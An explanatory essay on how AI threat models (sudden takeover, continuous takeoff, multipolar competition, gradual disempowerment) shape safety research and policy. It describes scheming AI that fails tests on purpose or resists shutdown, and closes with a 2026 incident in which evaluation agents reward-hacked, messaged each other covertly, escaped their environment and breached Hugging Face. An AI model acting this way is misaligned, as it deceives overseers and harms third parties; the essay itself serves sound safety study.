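# How threat models shape AI safety research and policy priorities

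## What is a threat model, and how does it lead to a priority?

In AI safety, a threat model is a causal account of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. It specifies which systems cause the harm, how they act, and through which failures. The term comes from computer security. A security engineer assumes an attacker with a particular motive and particular means, such as knowledge of one or two unpatched software flaws and a collaborator inside the organisation, and then builds defences against that attacker. Different attackers call for different defences, since a lock that stops an outsider may not stop an employee. Researchers, companies and governments similarly choose among interventions against AI risk, which are deliberate steps to reduce it, such as research programmes, company practices or laws. Which interventions look urgent depends heavily on the catastrophe people expect.

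Many threat models start from misalignment, the failure to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. For example, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on "loss-of-control risk assessment".

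In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in a personal capacity while at the AI laboratory DeepMind, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model describes how that AI then causes a catastrophe. One old risk model describes an AI that maximises a single numerical goal and acquires power and resources along the way. It suggests remedies, such as systems that optimise only mildly or that learn their goal from human behaviour, but without a development model, nobody can judge from it how likely such a system is. The prediction that powerful AI will grow out of language models is plausible, but it suggests no remedy because it doesn't describe anything going wrong. Shah proposes a threat model with both parts, in which neural networks acquire general skills from training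 on many tasks, the world then changes (a pandemic, say), and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. From this model he could list concrete research, including adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that provoke the failure, and systems that fall back on a safe default in unfamiliar conditions.

The likelihood and timing of a catastrophe are matters for a forecast, and how bad it would be is a value judgement. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains a causal story, a forecast and a value judgement. *Threat Model Literature Review*, published in November 2022 by Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind, summarises it. In Carlsmith's causal story, companies build capable AI systems that plan and understand power, some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently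 loses control to them. For his forecast, he split the story into six claims, gave each a probability and arrived at about 5% by 2070, which he would raise by a couple of percentage points. The last claim, that such a loss would amount to an existential catastrophe, is at least partly a value judgement. A reader could accept the whole causal story and still give a probability ten times lower or higher than Carlsmith's.

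### Four accounts of catastrophe

Threat models differ in how takeoff unfolds and how many actors hold power. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, too short for institutions to react. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. A singleton is a single actor, human or AI, with no effective rival at the highest level of decision-making. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems or AI-equipped actors hold comparable power. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) found that speed, number of actors and the AI systems' goals were enough to distinguish seven published scenarios.

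Threat models differ in two other ways that matter for priorities. First, in some accounts the AI seeks power, since power helps with almost any goal, while in others it causes harm without seeking power. Second, the harm can come in one event or build up over time. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" path, in which a superintelligent system directly causes a catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions aggravate each other until society can no longer recover.

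Most of the literature fits, loosely, under four accounts.

The oldest threat model is sudden takeover by a single AI system, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous. In a world otherwise much like today's, one AI quickly becomes vastly more capable than people. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, and uses it to take control.

In a second account, AI progresses continuously and spreads through the economy, and the less capable systems fail in ways people notice. In a story by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI-run corporation steals the money it manages. People then know about the danger, but society already relies on such systems too much to remove them.

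In the third account, competition among many AI systems causes the harm. In Andrew Critch's "Production Web" story, automated companies outcompete all others and keep expanding production until they exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Replacing one company with another would not prevent this, because the same competitive pressure acts on all of them.

Finally, gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), though Christiano had earlier described a society that pursues whatever is easy to measure until human values no longer guide it.

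| Account | Takeoff | Powerful actors | Does the AI seek power? | How the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Fast | One | Yes | In one event |
| Continuous progress with visible failures | Continuous | Several or many | Usually | Smaller failures, then one that nobody can reverse |
| Many competing systems | Either | Many | Not necessarily | Mostly by accumulation |
| Gradual disempowerment | Usually continuous | Many | Not necessarily | By accumulation |

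The table's rows overlap. The Production Web is about both competition and people losing their influence, and Critch also wrote a much faster version in which several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo described a takeoff with no sudden jump in which one AI still buys more hardware, improves itself faster than its rivals and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Power concentration also spans several rows. In this threat model, a few humans gain control with the help of AI, through either a coup or economic drift.

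Specialists spread probability across several threat models. In a survey from around 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a sudden superintelligence, 16% to Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems, 18% to his story about pursuing easily measured goals, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to everything else.

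### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Christiano, who measured takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles, popularised the term "slow takeoff" for continuous takeoff. Many readers, including Raymond Arnold for a long time, took it to mean a takeoff that needs more years. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Arnold argued that a continuous takeoff may well take less time, because moderately capable AI systems speed up AI research along the way, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Scott Alexander made the same point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* with graphs in which the "slow" curve is higher than the other everywhere.

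Arnold feared that policymakers new to the field would assume a "slow" takeoff was a distant one, so he preferred "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast". One reader fairly replied that "fast" naturally describes the slope of a curve, but the confusion matters in practice either way. Continuity determines whether there will be intermediate systems to learn from, but people also need enough time to apply what they learn.

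### From belief to priority

A threat model leads to a priority through four questions: what fails, when the failure becomes visible, who can act at that moment, and what people must therefore have done beforehand.

In one threat model, testing fails because the AI is scheming, which means that it hides its aims or behaviour from its overseers so that it can pursue those aims later. It behaves well in every evaluation because its developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down, and it stops behaving well once they can no longer do either. This part of the threat model does not depend on the speed of takeoff.

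Suppose the takeoff is fast and begins with a jump in ability. Systems before the jump are too weak to deceive anyone, so tests find no deception, and the system after the jump is too good at deception for the same tests to catch it. The failure becomes visible when the system acts. Legislatures and regulators cannot respond within days or weeks, and the developer may not be able to either. There may also be no useful warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. *takes on takeoff* lists reasons to care about discontinuities, one of which is that the time between a warning shot and the end could be "negative".

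The preparation must then be complete before the takeoff starts. Developers might get only one chance, according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. They could not rely on the ordinary cycle of testing, finding problems and improving, so their safety measures would have to work from the start. That is a reason to make a worst-case assumption and design safety methods to hold even if the AI is as adversarial as the evidence permits. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that if the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, the people already worried about it should expect to do most of the alignment research themselves.

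Under a continuous takeoff, the same failure shows up earlier, because some systems will try to deceive and do it badly before any can deceive perfectly. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit considers a developer who trains a large model and constantly checks it on "tripwires", a set of tasks that measure deception. No single training step takes the model from hopeless at deception to lethally good at it, so at some stage the developer has a fairly capable system with deceptive tendencies but little skill at deceiving. Researchers can test remedies on that system, and a real example may convince people who weren't persuaded by arguments.

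Many more people can act at that moment, including engineers who had no prior interest in catastrophe but need their product to work. Shlegeris expected industry to do a great deal of such work in this case. The work left to do beforehand is to build the tripwires, agree on when to slow or halt training, and find the parts of the problem that industry will neglect. Choosing a research project then means guessing, as he put it, "what things will be obvious to whom when". Iterative alignment (improving safety by building systems, observing their failures and correcting them in the next round) becomes a sensible main strategy.

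Readers of Kulveit's essay disputed the claim that the failure will be visible in time. One imagined an algorithm that goes from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in twenty-four hours, which is continuous by Kulveit's definition but seems to help nobody. Kulveit replied that a developer with fast enough oversight could still stop near human level, and might have installed that oversight after an earlier, smaller disaster. Another reader asked how the developer would know to stop if a misaligned AI could fake a plateau until it was far stronger. Clarke and Martin worried that AI systems that plan far ahead from the beginning might each conclude that small betrayals would be discovered, and wait. Quick fixes for every visible misbehaviour could also favour systems that conceal it. The case for learning from failures therefore depends not only on continuity but also on some systems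 attempting deception before they are skilled at it, and on somebody being able to notice and stop.

Few people are certain that one threat model is correct, so answering the four questions is seldom enough to set a priority. Someone dividing effort among threat models also has to consider leverage, which is how much one more unit of work would change the outcome if a given threat model is correct. Others look for robust interventions, which reduce risk under most plausible threat models.

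Researchers may not start from a threat model and derive their priorities from it. When a questioner asked Christiano why so few concrete threat models existed in writing, he guessed that authors do not see what to do with such a story, and that most are more excited by some specific idea of how their work will help. This surprised the questioner, who had assumed that a threat model usually lay behind that idea. Someone who fears a world run by incomprehensible AI systems seems to want different research from someone who fears one agent with a subtly wrong objective. Christiano answered that most people do have expectations on particular questions, such as how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences and how well humans will understand them. He was mainly wary of fleshing out a single story, since anything so concrete is almost certainly wrong. The two disagree less than it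 first seems, because those expectations bear on what fails and when people notice, and a researcher can act on them without combining them into one story.

### The DeepMind review of 2022

In *Threat Model Literature Review*, the DeepMind team judged ten threat models by whether they helped to generate and rank alignment projects, and warned against reading the results as all-things-considered verdicts. The team sorted the models by the technical cause of misalignment and by the path from there to catastrophe. The causes were specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the objective or feedback its designers gave it, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits the training but departs from the intended one in new situations. Eight of the ten lead to a misaligned AI that seeks power. The other two, the Production Web and Christiano's story about easy measurement,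 lead to harm from many systems interacting. This split reflects what alignment researchers had written by 2022 and is little evidence of which catastrophe is more likely.

The team thought Carlsmith's account had held up well but lacked a development model, which made it hard to derive concrete research questions. Richard Ngo's account described a specific deep learning system, so experimenters could more easily work on it. Evan Hubinger argued that training may well produce deceptive models. He proposed inspecting a model's inner workings early, before deception forms, because penalising deception afterwards would leave only the subtle kind. Nate Soares had predicted that AI abilities would at some point generalise far beyond the reach of alignment techniques. The reviewers found limited argument and limited current evidence for this, but they took from it a useful test, that a proposed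 technique should keep working at a high level of capability.

They found the Production Web plausible because it resembles existing problems, such as those with fossil fuel companies. They also noted commenters' objection that the existential risk disappears once each system does what its own operator wants. They were less convinced by the measurement story, because they thought people would probably fix such problems if no adversary was working against them.

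The team set out its own consensus threat model in a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* argues that the team's two-way classification is inadequate because it blurs the technical causes some of the original authors had in mind, and offers a more detailed guide to replace it.

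## What follows from expecting a sudden takeover by one AI system?

People who expect one AI system to take over suddenly usually conclude that researchers must finish the safety work before that system exists. Bostrom (2014) argued this in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky (2022) argued it with much less hope in *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across roughly the range of tasks that people can.) Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think one system could quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage. People would then get only one attempt at aligning it, earlier failures would not have prepared them, and few outsiders would help in time.

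### How one system could pull ahead

Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort grows in proportion to the system's ability. If I is ability, cI is effort and R is a constant recalcitrance, the rate of improvement is dI/dt = (c/R)I, which is exponential growth. Recalcitrance might even drop around human level, because a system that has just learned to read with understanding could absorb a library within weeks, and its owners could buy far more hardware to run it on. Neither step requires a better algorithm.

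Developers may now be seeing the beginning of this feedback. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. Cunningham and colleagues, writing the same month, found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Both claims can be true, because Bostrom's equation gives steady growth if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, however much of the work AI does. The evidence so far suggests that the loop exists, but does not show the explosive growth that a sudden takeover would need.

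A rapid takeoff matters because rivals may not have time to catch up. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and satellite launches, and found that the second country trailed the first by 1 to 60 months. A takeoff lasting hours or days would be over before a rival with such a lag had begun its own. The leader might win even if the takeoff lasted a year. For example, if each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, one that starts six months ahead will finish while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

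Readers of the book questioned this step in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. Grace noted that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it seize theirs. He agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

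### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky calls the first time people run an AI system so capable that it would kill everyone if misaligned the "first critical try". People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a failure on this try. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Scientists normally discover the ideas in such a textbook through many failed attempts, but here they would have neither the retries nor the hundred years. He estimates that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. He sets a low standard for success and would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

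Bostrom argues that experience with weaker AI systems would not show that a stronger one is safe. He imagines a world in which driverless cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter. People infer that smarter AI is safer, which is true of these systems. The pattern reverses when a scheming AI becomes strong enough to stop cooperating, which he calls the "treacherous turn". By then, critics have a record of false alarms and face opposition from a profitable industry. The AI might also fail tests deliberately to hide its progress. If it expects the next design to share its goals, it might break down in a way that gives engineers misplaced confidence in that design.

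Yudkowsky extends the point beyond deception. He argues that an AI seriously considers overpowering its creators only once it could succeed, so some problems may first appear in a system that is already dangerous. Researchers can try to provoke these problems earlier in the laboratory, but he thinks this helps only if they predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work in a much more capable system.

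Yudkowsky doubts the last condition because of human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and this worked tolerably until they developed technology such as contraception, which happened very quickly by evolutionary standards. Many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with reproduction then failed at the same time. This is a striking example, but only one, and he is quick to dismiss possible differences between natural selection and neural network training.

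Outsiders might not help even if the takeoff left them time to react. Bostrom thinks intelligence agencies could misread the signs and politicians could ignore the agencies. Even the Manhattan Project began only after several physicists worked hard to get President Roosevelt's attention. Bostrom adds that private individuals have the most influence if states remain oblivious, so they have a reason to plan for that case even if states are more likely to notice.

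### The research priorities

Researchers who can't observe the dangerous system in advance have to predict its behaviour from general principles. This is the argument for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent forms beliefs, makes decisions and modifies itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, focused on this from 2013. An experiment on a language model is evidence about that model and perhaps its near relatives, whereas a theorem about all agents of a certain kind also covers agents much more capable than any that exist. But the theorem is of little use if real neural networks don't satisfy its assumptions.

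Expecting a sudden takeover also makes corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, attractive. Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to build a safe superintelligence. Developers could give it exactly the values that people would want on reflection and then let it act without further human control, but he considers those values far too complicated to teach correctly on the first attempt. Alternatively, developers could build an AI whose values are imperfect but which lets people stop or change it. That would restore some of the chances to correct mistakes that a sudden takeover would remove.

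An AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying switched on. Suppose a designer gives an AI one reward for doing its work and another for shutting down when someone presses a button. The AI has a reason to keep people away from the button if it expects more reward from working, and to press the button itself if it expects more from shutting down. If the designer makes the two exactly equal, the AI has no reason to keep the button working. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown, but Yudkowsky reports that it didn't find one. Developers may be able to train a system to behave this way in familiar situations, but he expects the behaviour to fail in unfamiliar ones because it conflicts with the rest of the system's reasoning.

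Developers must also choose their safety methods before deployment. Bostrom thinks that at the slow end of a fast takeoff, people might still have time to carry out a simple action they had already planned, but not to design a new one. This lowers the value of methods that mainly detect trouble. Yudkowsky writes that if developers discover that a moderately capable AI is planning to kill them, they still don't know how to build a more capable one that isn't. He and Hubinger also warn that training an AI against a detector favours whatever the detector misses.

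This threat model also gives researchers reasons to publish less. Open research normally helps science, but here it also helps the followers catch up with the leader, and Bostrom notes that a small group is more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier progress is public. He advises researchers to avoid problems whose solution would speed up AI more than it speeds up methods of control. But if researchers keep their arguments secret, other people can't correct them. One reader of *AGI Ruin* admitted avoiding some of its subjects in public for fear of giving ideas to bad actors. Another thought such caution had done more harm than good.

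If one project will decide the outcome, its staff, security and safety methods matter more than the industry's average practice. That project is also easier to monitor than the whole field. Bostrom suggests that an agency could track the leading project by monitoring the several best-funded ones, while preventing all dangerous work would also require watching many small groups and individuals.

### The pivotal act

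Even if the first group to build a sufficiently powerful AI is careful, a careless competitor could build one six months later. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the first group must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also argues that no AI could be weak enough to be safe and still perform a pivotal act, because stopping every other developer requires doing things people cannot do for themselves, and an AI able to do those things is dangerous.

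The proposal affects which research looks worthwhile. Many alignment methods might work on a chatbot or a research assistant, but Yudkowsky thinks most would fail on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world.

One reader replied that many alignment researchers ignore pivotal acts because they expect a takeoff in which no project gains a vast lead and misaligned systems cause smaller disasters first. Careful developers could then stay ahead, catch failures early and spread good practice. Many ordinary actions over several years would provide the same protection as a pivotal act.

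Critics also consider the plan dangerous. A group that destroys everyone else's chips is attacking companies and countries that never agreed to it. If they learn of the plan, they have a reason to race or to strike first, and Bostrom thought a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire. The group would also have to run the kind of system it understands least. Yudkowsky himself compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents it. Even if everything works, a few people end up with power over everybody else. Supporters can answer that the alternative is extinction, but that is true only if competitors would soon catch up and could not be stopped peacefully.

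### Why MIRI turned to arguing for a halt

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In 2017, after its work on agent foundations, it began a more engineering-heavy research programme. Its researcher Nate Soares described that programme in 2020 as having "largely failed".

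In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, a decision it explained in its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Politicians and the public had also responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI's leaders had predicted. At a US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI still called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. In a follow-up on communications, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Such a halt would serve the main purpose of a pivotal act, which is to prevent the next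 dangerous project, but governments would enforce it instead of an AI.

MIRI's new strategy rests on the same threat model as its old one. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon said that a true superintelligence would probably give whoever had it a decisive advantage over all other actors. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, presents MIRI as the first organisation to urge people to start work on the problem before it became an emergency, and its title makes clear what outcome they expect from superintelligence. MIRI did change its estimate of tractability, expecting less progress from further technical research and more from further political effort. The shift on politics also weakens a premise of the original argument, because outsiders turned out to be more willing to listen before a catastrophe than the argument had assumed.

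People who accept the danger can still disagree with the strategy. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI recorded her dissent in the update itself. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength and that technical work on safety standards would persuade regulators and laboratories better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. The reader added that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein, and then progress came suddenly. Another commenter, writing as part of MIRI, conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

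### Does the argument need takeover to be easy?

Joseph Carlsmith has objected that the classic arguments, including those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rely heavily on the assumption that an AI can take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes. Such an AI needs only a slight preference for a world it controls to have a reason to take over. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. Training an AI not to lie or kill also gives little protection if it can take over in many other ways.

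Without that assumption, the AI has to compare the likely result of a takeover attempt with the best it could get by cooperating. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, peaceful cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. Better security lowers that chance, and a better peaceful alternative raises the threshold. If the only routes to takeover involve lying to people or hacking data centres, even fairly crude training against lying and hacking might be enough to prevent an attempt.

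This changes the priorities, because researchers need to study the motives and options of AI systems that are capable but could still fail if they tried to take over, and to learn how to use them safely. Carlsmith thinks such systems could help with alignment research, cybersecurity and perhaps coordination between people before anyone builds stronger ones. He says his earlier report on power-seeking AI paid too little attention to these trade-offs.

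Defenders of the classic argument reply that it will apply eventually, because somebody will build an AI that can easily take over. Carlsmith anticipates this reply and considers it at least partly right. Yudkowsky would add that a safe, weak system doesn't stop a competitor from building a dangerous, strong one. He also doubts that people could safely use a weaker AI's most valuable ideas. He argues that they would have to trust the AI unless they could foresee all the effects of its plan, which would mean it was less capable than they are in that field.

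The disagreement is therefore about how much useful safety work an AI can do before it, or a successor, could easily take over. Yudkowsky's point about checking is most convincing for plans that act on the whole world at once. Researchers can check a proof or repeat an experiment without foreseeing all its consequences, although a scheming AI could still hide errors in work its overseers only partly understand.

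## What follows from expecting continuous progress with visible failures?

People who expect AI to progress continuously usually conclude that developers can make it safe by trial and error, because each system's failures should resemble its successor's but do less damage. Companies will fix many of these failures for commercial reasons, so people who worry about catastrophe can concentrate on the ones companies will miss. Leading AI companies have adopted much of this view. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is some of the best evidence so far on whether this approach works.

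### Christiano's measure of takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth several times faster than the world economy's current rate. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days.

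Christiano's definition implies that AI transforms the economy while it is still too weak to double output in a year. Many people would then be using such systems, seeing them fail and losing money when they did. He expected this because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact as AGI. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception. He thought the best argument against his view was that humans vastly outcompete chimpanzees. If the last AI before AGI is comparable to a chimpanzee, it will be of little use and developers will learn little from it. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every system useful.

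*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains why the definition guarantees less warning than it seems to. Suppose AI can replace people in any job, human output stays at 1, and AI output starts at 1/81 and triples every year. After four years, AI output has reached 1 and total output has nearly doubled, from 1.01 to 2. In the fifth year, AI output rises to 3 and total output doubles to 4. With a little growth in human output as well, this takeoff would count as slow. Yet the economy grows by only about 2% in the first year and 7% in the second, and AI goes from about 1% of output to three-quarters of it in five years.

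Businesses may also adopt AI slowly, so a developer could have a system capable of taking over before economic output grows unusually fast. Some critics of using growth as a measure think this is likely. Growth is therefore only a rough guide to how long developers will have with systems that fail in the same ways as dangerous ones but do survivable harm, and the length of that period is what matters for research.

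### Shlegeris's argument

Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that people already worried about catastrophe would do most alignment research in a fast takeoff, while industry would do much of it in a slow one. If so, the job of safety researchers also depends on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, they resemble an ordinary scientific field trying to solve a technical problem.

In a slow takeoff, a company whose AI ignores customers' instructions has to address the problem, even if its managers don't worry about extinction. Its engineers will also be in charge of aligning the powerful systems that come later. Shlegeris worried that they would be too careless in some ways and fail to plan ahead in others. He thought that safety researchers working now are collaborating with these future engineers and should look for the parts of the problem the engineers will neglect. For instance, customers will demand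 a way to make AI follow instructions, but they are less likely to demand a way to find out whether an AI that follows instructions has hidden aims.

This changed how Shlegeris understood several well-known alignment schemes. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person working with copies of an AI produces better answers than the AI could alone, developers train a new AI to imitate those answers, and the process repeats. Shlegeris had thought of such schemes as inventions that nobody else would come up with. He came to believe that developers would use the simple versions by default, because people who use AI to answer questions all day will obviously also use it to check the next AI. He summed this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". On this view, the schemes describe the natural limits of what developers would do anyway,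 though he left open whether developers would go that far.

How far continuous progress should change researchers' choice of projects depends much on when AI systems become agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps of their own. In one reply to Shlegeris, a reader imagined a language model that understands its situation and keeps steering its work towards romantic fiction. Its developer would lose money and have to study how to change an AI's aims. But if AI spreads through the economy as a passive tool and agents arrive only at the end, industry will have learned little about the dangerous systems from its years of work on earlier problems. Researchers should then choose much the same projects as in a fast takeoff. Companies were already selling agents widely by 2026, which makes the case where agents arrive early look more realistic.

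Another reader objected that research takes time no matter how many people work on it. If it takes a year longer than the takeoff, it will finish too late even if the takeoff is slow. New ideas also take time to win people over, and scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics. If some way of building AI can't be made safe, people would much rather know five years before the takeoff than during it. These points are compatible with Shlegeris's argument, but they add to the list of neglected work problems that industry would eventually take up, but too late.

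### Problems that training hides

A more serious objection is that the danger may never become obvious, even if progress is slow. John Wentworth makes this case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* with the example of a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers remove the messages, so customers have as many problems as before but the executive can't see them any more. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and developers train the model on the ratings, has the same effect. It fixes some problems that people notice but favours behaviour whose problems they overlook, even if the model isn't clever or deceptive.

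Shlegeris answered a similar objection by pointing to Facebook. Many machine learning researchers had noticed while using it that its news feed optimised for clicks in a way people disliked, and he expected people to notice slight misalignment in other popular systems. His critic replied that Facebook had then moved to other metrics. Companies adjust a product until customers stop complaining, which leaves the problems nobody notices. Both could be right, since people may remember that such systems can be misaligned even after the obvious examples have gone.

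Wentworth also describes failures that involve no concealment. In one, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and never thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but its harm to people would have shown up only in a test lasting decades.

He concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because humanity probably survives the others anyway. This assumes that trial and error, where it can work, will work without researchers' help. If it works only when somebody has built the monitoring, reads the results and is willing to stop, extra effort could be decisive in those cases too. One reader added that feedback is a matter of degree, and that researchers can often restate an apparently untestable problem in a form they can test.

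### From argument to company policy

OpenAI made continuous progress part of its strategy through "iterative deployment", releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use and misuse them. In February 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, argued that the safest course was to reach AGI soon but with a slow takeoff. He expected that starting early would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump, and that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest version of this case and reports that it was stronger than expected. The case depends on whether building AI sooner would slow the later stages. The argument also supports what a company selling AI would want to do anyway, which is a reason to check it carefully.

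Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed less firmly to one threat model. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for the difficulty of alignment. Anthropic thought that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to produce evidence of the danger and raise the alarm. But it also argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers needed access to the most capable models. This was one of its reasons for building them.

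In September 2026 OpenAI still wrote that its safety work starts with the problems it sees in today's coding agents. It promised to slow or stop work on any system it decided it could not adequately safeguard. This policy protects people only if OpenAI recognises in time that its safeguards are inadequate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it ran them in closed-off computer environments without some of its usual safeguards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to leave each other messages through a shared software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report,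 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which OpenAI calls reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept hacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. The grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

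Signs of trouble had appeared for weeks, as the continuous account predicts:

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
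| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the software service, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected its agents to the attack |

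The early July repair closed particular security holes without changing the agents' tendency to look for others. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board and were online again. Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had increased during training. Its engineers had treated a symptom, much as Wentworth feared, although nobody had trained the agents to hide the underlying problem.

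Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to a news story in The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI discovered its part only because agents had also attacked its internal systems, which they did not need to do to reach Hugging Face. Investigators then found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. A less conspicuous group of agents might have gone unnoticed for longer.

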